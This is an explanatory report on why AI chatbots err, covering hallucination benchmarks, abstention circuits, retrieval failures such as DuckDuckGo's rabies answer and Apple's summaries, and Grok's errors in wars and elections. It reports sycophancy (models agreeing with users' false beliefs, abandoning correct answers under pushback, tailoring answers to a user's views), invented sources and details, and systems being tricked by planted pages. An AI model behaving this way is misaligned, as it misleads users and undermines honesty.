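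By early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the top net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and therefore about 12% incorrectly. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had a net score of 43 in an earlier snapshot, with 67% correct and about 24% wrong. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy. Models also don't seem to have memorised the published questions, since scores on public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models.

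The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which ranks the models differently. For Fable 5.2, it is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%, a rate that a model of its size can reach by declining most questions. Because the rate measures restraint rather than how much a model can answer, it is only useful alongside accuracy.

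### Signals inside the model

A model can abstain at the right times only if its computation distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Earlier researchers found small groups of model components, called circuits, that recognise entities such as people, and traced some hallucinations to errors in these circuits. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched ten small models for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains.

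Just before the first word of each response, the researchers compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance. But the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

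A median of about 5% of the components drove the choice between answering and abstaining. The components that promote answering act in the earlier layers of the network, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the first group tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the second a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is in control rather than knowledge.

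That claim may be too strong for birthdays. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, which is not quite the same as asking for a fact missing from the training data. The models were also far smaller than current commercial ones. Still, a simple program trained on the activity of these components chose between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more accurately than the models did by default, so the models contained useful information that their answers did not reflect.

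### Objections and replies

The theory uses a simplified definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for sums, where a model can work out answers that nobody has written down.

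Das and Srivastava strengthen this result under the same assumptions. They show that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not prevent this. For arbitrary facts, their result also rules out an apparent solution, which was to train a badly calibrated model that still says new things.

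Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, though some people have concluded from results like these that it is. Their theorem applies to calibrated base models, and they think post-training should sacrifice calibration to avoid errors. They also point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers never hallucinates if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. They are right, but such a program would be of little use as a chatbot. In practice, a model has to give up some good answers to avoid errors, and the results for GPT-5-mini suggest that it can give up few for each error it avoids.

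Models can also make confident errors when they have the relevant information, as in the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe. Telling a model to abstain when unsure helps only if its uncertainty predicts its errors, and Agnimo and colleagues found that in three older models it often did not. Kalai and colleagues would instead judge a model's behaviour, checking whether it abstains more as the stated penalty for errors rises. But they concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a model that does well under explicit rules may still guess in ordinary use.

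It is harder to establish whether incentives cause the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the theory names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but does not separate them empirically. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve a reference in both cases, but the honest response differs.

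Developers can evidently overcome the incentive to guess and train models to abstain more, even though most well-known tests give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 4 models now make very few wrong guesses on a public leaderboard.

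## Why do they misread sources that are in front of them?

Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, but the model can still misread what it receives. It usually gets short passages cut from web pages, often without the details a person would use to judge them, such as the date, the name of the site or the paragraph that says who made the claim. The model also takes in the user's question, and a false statement there can mislead it much as a false web page can.

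### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks a search-based chatbot, "Has Anna Keller resigned?" Keller is the mayor of a small town and is still in office.

The software first interprets the question and turns it into a search query, perhaps "Anna Keller resigned". The user asked whether she resigned, but the query is worded as if she did. It also doesn't specify that she is the mayor, because the user didn't.

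A search engine then retrieves pages that match those words. One reports that a novelist called Anna Keller has resigned from a prize jury. Another, from 2019, covers the mayor's resignation from an earlier job as council treasurer. A third is a satirical story about the mayor resigning, and the fourth is a local newspaper article quoting a rival councillor who claims that Keller has resigned. All four pages match the query, but none shows that the mayor has resigned. There is probably no page reporting that the mayor went to work as usual.

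Next, the software chooses a few passages to give to the model. It may rank them by how closely they match the question and by the site's reputation. A passage taken from the middle of a page can be missing the date at the top or the label that marks the site as satire. Developers can attach these details to each passage, but the model may still ignore them.

The model then condenses the passages. "Councillor Brandt said on Tuesday that the mayor had resigned, which the mayor's office denied" might become "Anna Keller resigned on Tuesday". The shorter version omits the speaker and the denial, and it gives the day of the claim as the day of the resignation. Chatbots may have wider trouble telling claims from facts. Newswav's *AI chatbots fail to grasp that people might believe false information* describes a study in which chatbots failed to distinguish the certainty of "I know it will rain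 tomorrow" from the uncertainty of "I believe it will rain tomorrow".

Last, the software attaches citations. In some systems the model generates a reference with each sentence, while in others a separate program matches finished sentences to pages. Both methods can link to a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence. If the answer about Keller cites both the newspaper and the report about the novelist, it looks better supported than it would with one link, although neither page supports it.

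Accurate summarizing can't make up for retrieving the wrong passages. If someone asks about a mayor and every passage retrieved is about a novelist with the same name, even a perfect summary with perfect citations will mislead them.

### The rabies answer

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely reported that Donald Trump had died, after errors at several of these steps. One screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes that he had died. Search Assist gave the date as 7 June 2026. It added that JD Vance had died of rabies first and that the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had advised unconventional treatments.

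The press disagreed about what kind of error this was. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* called it "a striking example of AI hallucination" but added that the chatbot was not entirely to blame. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributed it partly to a model "hallucinating connections" between sources and partly to a coordinated campaign by anti-AI activists. *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI* (Mirchandani, 2026) said that someone tricked the assistant into repeating a fabricated story.

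Mirchandani's description fits best. The fake news page on WKNA49 reported the deaths, and the answer repeated that report. The AI Incident Database describes the details about Kennedy as repeated, which suggests that the system copied them rather than invented them. The answer therefore matched its source, and the error was a contextual failure because the system treated a prank as news. The error is a "hallucination" only in the broad sense that Huang and colleagues use, which covers any answer that conflicts with the facts.

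The link to the unrelated ABC News report was a separate fault. The report could not support any part of the answer, but citing a national broadcaster alongside an obscure site made the claim look corroborated. If the model also mixed material from the ABC report into its account, Dellinger's phrase would accurately describe that part.

DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", which explains why the false page existed but not why the system accepted it. The death of a US president would be on the front page of every news site within minutes, so finding it on only one unfamiliar site is strong evidence that it did not happen. Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because it uses other companies' models, including small ones from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and its answers will reflect those models' mistakes. But Search Assist, not those companies, retrieved the WKNA49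 page and passed it on.

### Apple's shortened headlines

A system can also make mistakes when its source is reliable and nobody is trying to trick it. In October 2024 Apple introduced a feature that uses a language model to summarize the notifications on a user's phone. The feature did not search for sources or choose between them, so its errors came from the summarizing.

In December 2024 the feature shortened a BBC alert to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, describes a similar error, in which the feature shortened a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". AppleWorld.Today (2025) reports two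 more errors. Luke Littler appeared in one summary as the winner of the world darts championship before the final had started, and some users of the BBC Sport app received another with the false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Leaving out one word can make a summary false. The Netanyahu summary omitted "warrant" and so reported an arrest that had only been authorised and might never happen. Headlines are particularly hard to shorten because an editor has already cut every word that could be spared. The model was also small. Willison understood it to have about 3 billion parameters, or weights, so that it could run on the phone.

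Apple's summaries contradicted the text they were meant to condense, so they are intrinsic hallucinations by Ji and colleagues' definition. The word "hallucination" fits them better than it fits DuckDuckGo's answer, which some of the press described that way. Apple's alerts were also harder for readers to doubt, because they appeared as notifications from the BBC and had no list of sources to inspect.

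Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to let a language model write headlines without human review. Apple could hardly have people review summaries that each phone produces from its owner's notifications, so its realistic choices were to improve the model, exclude news or warn users. In January 2025, it turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3, a change it told the BBC was temporary, according to T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended*. Apple also began labeling the summaries in the settings as a beta feature that might contain errors.

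Apple restored the summaries for news and entertainment apps with iOS 26 in September 2025, after switching them back on in the test versions described in heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*. 9to5Mac noted that Apple disclosed little about what it had changed. Users now saw a warning, quoted in SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify Information." Anyone who follows that advice has to open the original alert, which removes most of the benefit of a summary.

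### When the web has no good answer

Data voids make a model more likely to use a bad source. Google's advice to eat rocks came from one that existed because hardly anyone had taken the question seriously. Others exist because an event never happened or is too recent for reporters to have checked.

Reliable outlets rarely report that something has not happened. Before June 2026, no newspaper had reason to print that Trump did not have rabies. A search that combines his name with death from rabies will therefore mainly find pages by people who made or repeated the claim. The usual preference for the page that best matches the question then favours the false claim.

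Such a void may close when someone publishes a correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months, including answers that accepted AI-generated pictures as real. Some chatbots answered correctly a few days later, often citing Full Fact's new articles, while others kept giving wrong answers. The count doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors, but the later corrections suggest that some of the errors occurred because no page correcting the claim existed yet.

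When a topic has few reliable sources, a chatbot can avoid error by declining to answer, but access to search seems to have made that rarer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news in August 2024 and again a year later, after they had gained live web search. The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. By subtraction, correct rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%.

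The chatbots became both more useful and more misleading. Search probably explains much of the change, since it gives a model something to summarise when it would previously have declined to answer, but the models also changed during that year. The products tested in 2025 are now old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

### When the page and the training data disagree

Training fixes a model's weights at a certain date, and pages retrieved later may contradict what the model learned. A model trained before June 2026 would have learned that Trump was alive. The WKNA49 page contradicted that, but an accurate report would have done the same if he had really died.

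Neither retrieved pages nor training data can always take priority. A search product has to let new pages override the training data, because otherwise it could not report recent deaths, elections or resignations. The same policy lets a fake page override correct information. If the developer instead tunes the model to rely more on its training, planted stories will have less effect, but more of its answers will be out of date.

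The New York Times article of April 2026 on Google's AI Overviews includes an answer that failed in this second way. It gave outdated information about the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who died in July 2025. Search does not reliably prevent such errors, because old pages stay online. Decades of articles describe a famous person as alive, and far fewer report the death. If a passage appears without its date, the model has no sign that it is old.

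People usually settle a conflict like this by asking what else would be true if each report were correct. If a president had died, a successor would have taken the oath and other governments would have sent condolences. A chatbot could search for those events before answering, though this would take more time and computing power. It would probably have found nothing to support the WKNA49 story and much to support a report of Hogan's death.

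### False premises in the question

The false claim can also be in the question. When the philosopher Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major fell in a pond, the only source for that event was Fisher's question. The query about Trump and rabies also contained a false claim, but in that case the search found a page that made the same claim.

Models accept such premises partly because of how they generate text. People seldom ask when something happened unless it did, so in ordinary writing a date usually follows the question "When did she die?" A reply that rejects the premise is less likely to follow, and the model has to learn in later training when to give one. How well it learns this may depend on what else that training rewards.

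In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with chatbots trained to sound friendly. "Sycophancy" here means agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite every response in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Meta's Llama on the rewritten responses.

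The researchers compared each warm model with its original on 1,625 questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four tasks, so 7.43 better represents the typical effect.

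The difference grew when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more errors on such questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points even without a false belief, but it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

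The researchers checked whether retraining had damaged the models in other ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm style therefore seems to be the cause, although the two sets of rewritten responses may have differed in other respects. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

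Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and inaccuracy may go together in a model. People often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to be kind, so a model trained on their conversations may learn to combine warmth with inaccuracy. Human raters may also have rewarded friendly answers over correct ones in earlier training. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It's also unclear how much the problem affects commercial products, because all five models date from 2024, companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine distress with a factual question may be rare.

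### When the user objects

In the Oxford experiment, the question contained the false belief. University College London and UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, studied what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. They presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. It covers up to 33 leading models, nine climate and environmental datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions on climate policy (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

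Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article, reports that the best models scored 88% to 96% on textbook-style factual questions. They scored only 71% to 77% when they had to judge whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, a task much closer to what a search-based chatbot does with a web page. When asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about the same as the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options.

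The researchers then challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection.

That last figure covers only the answers that changed. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that a model can reverse its answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, which sounds like 80% of all challenges. If those reversals account for the fall in accuracy, roughly a quarter of all correct answers changed at the first objection, and about a third changed in total.

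Press coverage of the study lost some context too. In the UN News account, all the models gave in and some endorsed falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, attributes these false statements to every model. Human writers also drop a "some" when they condense, so a chatbot that summarised Heath's article accurately could still overstate the finding.

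A model that changes its answer after an objection is not always at fault. Users sometimes correct real mistakes, and a chatbot should accept those corrections. Fabricated evidence is also hard to reject without a way to check it. But simple disagreement adds no information, so the reversals at that stage are the clearest failures in the study.

Some chatbots adapt their answers to a user's apparent views even when the user has not objected to anything. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness posed as a user with conventional views and as one inclined to conspiracy theories, and asked chatbots whom to trust on climate. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, recommended climate scientists and journalists to the conventional user. It offered the other user "a solid line-up of climate truth-tellers", some of whom appear in a database of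 people who spread climate misinformation.

The language of a prompt affects both how accurate a model is and how often it agrees with a claim. UNESCO and University College London tested five models in 13 languages and found average scores of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared how often models agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral in different languages. The link between language and response was small to moderate, at 0.21 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models were more neutral in English and other languages with plenty of training text but still tended to agree more in Arabic, so a model may endorse a claim in Arabic that it stays neutral about in English.

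## What happens when people ask chatbots about breaking news and elections?

In the first hours after an attack or a disaster, a chatbot has few reliable pages to retrieve. Witnesses post videos within minutes, other people repost old footage as new, and reporters may need hours to confirm what happened. Elections raise a different problem because the correct information, which officials publish well in advance, varies by address.

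### Why the first hours are hard

Chatbots answer questions about recent news well if someone has already published the answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with live web search on 14 days in February 2026. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and GPT-5 got 85.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. The best systems scored 11% to 13% lower in a one-day check without answer options.

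Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. The researchers also put false details into some questions, as a user who misremembers a story might. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70% on these.

Every question in the main test had a BBC article that answered it. An hour after an explosion, there may be no such article, and the person asking may have just read an inaccurate post about the explosion. Both weaknesses therefore matter more in the first hours after an event than they did in the test.

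Pictures and videos are even harder to check. A video rarely shows where or when it was filmed, so fact-checkers compare its buildings and signs with maps and look for earlier copies online. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (Factnameh, 2026), Alex Mahadevan, a media literacy specialist at the Poynter Institute, explains that a chatbot guesses what an image shows, partly from the wording of the question, rather than examining it as an investigator would. Mahadevan recommends asking the chatbot to read out visible text or list the objects in the frame, and avoiding "Is this real?", which pushes the model to guess beyond the image.

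### Grok's answers during wars and attacks

People often ask about breaking news and elections on the social network X, where users have been able to tag xAI's chatbot Grok under any post since March 2025. Grok's answer appears in the same thread, where others can read and copy it. This makes its errors easier to document than those of chatbots that answer in private, so the many published cases don't show that Grok is worse than its competitors.

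The first large study, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), covers the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days. DFRLab used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 that concerned the conflict, and almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab didn't grade all 130,000 answers, and its evidence about accuracy comes from a few viral posts.

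One of those posts showed an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, and had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times and received 312 answers. Of the answers given before a correction appeared under the post, 31% confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

Grok's wrong answers included both invented details and a real event taken out of context. Some answers reported that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Others attributed the damage to a missile attack on the airport on 4 May, which did happen but wasn't what the video showed.

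Grok made a similar contextual error when it accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real, based on news reports from CBS, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but a report that missiles have hit a city can't show that a particular video of the damage is genuine.

Grok handled one rumour well. A post with over four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same user had previously posted the claim as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's answers about it, and all of them said that Grok could not verify the claim.

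A month later, Grok misidentified a news photo from Gaza, and people shared its answer elsewhere as proof that newspapers had misused an old photo. The Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana had photographed a girl pleading for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. When a user asked whether the picture was from 2014, Grok said it was and that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq. In another answer, it wrongly credited a named Reuters photographer. That photographer did take pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, but Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found none that matched.

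After users objected, Grok gave the correct photographer, date and place on 28 July, but it repeated the false claim the next day. A correction in one thread doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can repeat the error when someone else asks.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them, but Grok told users that the bystander was Edward Crabtree. The name came from an article on a fake news site, which included an "exclusive interview" from Crabtree's hospital bed. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* notes that the site's address was registered on the day of the shooting and that the supposed reporter's photo changed each time the page reloaded. Grok's error was a contextual failure, much like DuckDuckGo's rabies answer.

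When asked about the genuine video of Ahmed and the gunman, Grok described "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree" and mentioned a fallen branch and a damaged car. None of this was in the video, so the answer was false even if Grok was describing some other clip. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes two more of Grok's errors. Grok identified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage, citing CNN among its sources, and attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone.

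Grok withdrew the cyclone answer after a user pressed it to look again. But pressing a chatbot is an unreliable way to check an answer, because chatbots also abandon correct answers under pressure, as the UNESCO tests on climate questions showed. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports, though, that Grok's answers about Bondi improved as users kept correcting it. When the magazine asked xAI how the errors had occurred, it received what looked like an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

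In March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central station. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and someone posted a video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) records that Grok repeated the caption's claim, a contextual failure, and also called a genuine photo of the fire AI-generated. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about the same footage, it replied that the video matched one published by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. The match was invented, though the precise date and street made it look as if someone had traced the clip.

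Grok's most serious errors in that war concerned a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A missile hit the school on the first day and killed 160 children and five staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Grok said that footage of the strike showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that pictures of the victims' graves came from Jakarta. The Peshawar answer was a contextual failure, because it linked new footage to a real but unrelated event. The Jakarta answer could be an invention or a confusion with older pictures of graves. Both answers gave people a reason to dismiss evidence of a real attack.

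Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, also found that the answer could depend on the language of the question. When users asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When they asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. In another case, it read the words on a missile as "Death to Israel", although the message was about "Epstein Island victims". Grok invented the missile's wording and at least part of both explanations of the video, which showed no real event.

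During the same weeks Grok also directed many people to accurate information. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted Grok's replies that mentioned the service. They rose from three on the day before the war to 214 on 1 March, and by the ceasefire on 8 April there were 560 in 17 languages. Some relied on Factnameh's work to confirm that the Minab footage was genuine. The replies show that Grok could find and use professional fact-checks within days of an event, but ASL19 didn't grade them, so the total doesn't measure accuracy.

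### How quickly and how accurately Grok answers

Viral mistakes can't show how Grok performs on ordinary requests. Two studies that used large samples of requests compared Grok with Community Notes, X's system of corrections by volunteers. Anyone who meets the entry requirements can write a note, but X displays it only if contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026, *Asking Grok*) randomly sampled Grok's replies from the first three months after its launch on X. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Wack and Warren (2026, *Fact-check?*) studied only such requests, using a 10% random sample of posts that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true".

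| | Bobek and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to May 2025 | January and February 2026 |
| Sample | 169,137 requests of all kinds | 47,899 requests for verification |
| Median time for Grok to reply | 2.68 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Median time until a note appeared, if one did | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |

The two studies timed notes from different starting points, so comparing their figures doesn't show that Community Notes became faster. In both studies, Grok usually answered hours before X displayed a note, and most posts never got one. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had questioned.

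Grok's replies typically reach few people. The median reply in the 2025 sample had 44 views and no likes or reposts, whereas everyone who sees a post can also see a note displayed under it. A false reply can still spread if someone copies it elsewhere, as people did with the answer about the girl in Gaza. Most replies also give readers little to check them against. In the 2026 sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

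Neither study measured whether the answers were right. The best evidence on accuracy comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, in which Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared Grok's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures are 57.9% and 59.3%.

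Bobek and colleagues mention the 54.5% without the human figure, which makes Grok look much less reliable than the comparison suggests. If Grok agrees with a fact-checker almost as often as a second fact-checker does, many of the disagreements probably come from posts that are hard to rate. These results measure agreement, not accuracy, and they don't support the claim that Grok is wrong nearly half the time. The versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

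Grok can also tell users that a post is true, whereas X never displays a Community Note that confirms a post. Community Notes therefore can't help a user who wrongly doubts an accurate report. When Grok gave a clear verdict in the 2026 sample, it rated 51% of the questioned posts true. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity, another search-based chatbot, assess a sample of the posts. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" ratings and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is only moderate evidence that Grok's ratings were correct, because two chatbots that retrieve the same bad page may make the same mistake.

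These averages are compatible with the wartime errors. Wack and Warren found that 90% of the answered requests disputed a stated fact or event, while only 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic. The published failures come mainly from that 5%. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* similarly suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many requests, but advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict.

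Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, one of its own sources. In June 2025 it cited a Community Note in 67 of its answers about the fake airport video, and its accuracy improved once the note appeared. If users ask Grok instead of writing notes, it will have fewer such corrections to find. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* (2026) describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without the chatbot. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Something else could have caused the decline, and AI programs now write some of the notes.

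### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact's before-and-after tests, which began in February 2026, show more directly how much chatbots depend on someone else having checked a claim. Full Fact's reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini neutrally worded questions.

In one test, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. All three gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its article. Grok and one version of Gemini also corrected their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, citing Full Fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described that picture as real.

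Some second answers contained new errors. Full Fact asked whether the British prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said no, but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After the article appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Mamdani took office only in January 2026, so this error may have come from older training data.

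The chatbots also rejected genuine material. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, before and after Full Fact published its article. A user wary of AI-generated images would have found that answer easy to believe.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which may not behave like the apps most people use, and had given the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. OpenAI was right to consider the links important, because a model that can't open a video must rely mostly on the text around it. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online. The test therefore shows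 that Gemini could find a published correction, but not how it would have answered before one existed.

### Voter guides and ballot deadlines

Chatbots have given wrong answers to practical questions about voting, even though the correct answers are usually already available. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, Grok falsely told users that the deadline to change the candidates on the ballot had passed in nine states. Five US secretaries of state complained to Elon Musk in August 2024, and X then began directing people with election questions to an official voting website.

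Earlier that year, election officials and AI researchers had rated five models' answers to questions such as where to find the nearest polling place. GPT-4, the most accurate model, still got one answer in five wrong, according to AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). Later products did better on similar questions. In a nonprofit's 2025 tests in six swing states, reported by the news site CyberScoop, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained verifiable errors. The two tests used different questions and methods, so they don't show exactly how much the technology improved.

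In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the Washington Post gave six chatbots a harder task. It asked them for guides to all the races that a particular voter could vote in, and examined about 3,000 of the results. To write such a guide, a chatbot has to work out the voter's districts from an address, find which seats are up for election, and match candidates to them. If it gets the districts wrong, the rest of the guide can be useless, even if it describes the candidates accurately.

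The most widely repeated result comes from Wilkins (2026), *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, which reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did give a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. The article's subheading describes the first figure as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but a missing district is an omission, not a false statement. If both percentages describe the same set of guides, about 41% gave the right district, 11% gave a wrong one and 48% gave none. A wrong district may lead a voter to read about candidates who aren't on the ballot, whereas a voter given no district at least knows to look it up.

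Some guides contained more obvious errors. ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a Senate race for a seat that was not up for election, and a guide for Wyoming presented candidates for local office as candidates for federal seats. The false information usually came from AI-generated websites, so the chatbots may have accurately copied claims that another model had invented. That would be a contextual failure, because the chatbots treated those pages as reliable sources.

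Relatively few people were exposed to such errors. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October. Only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose. Most of that 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues.

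The US has more than 260 million adults, so Pew's 8% is about 21 million people. The "few" in Pew's headline is therefore consistent with the "millions" in NPR's report on chatbots' voting errors, McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Combining Pew's 8% with the Post's error rates would not give the number of these people who were misled, because many will have asked about a single candidate or policy, which doesn't require the chatbot to know where they live.

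## What happens when the question is about health?

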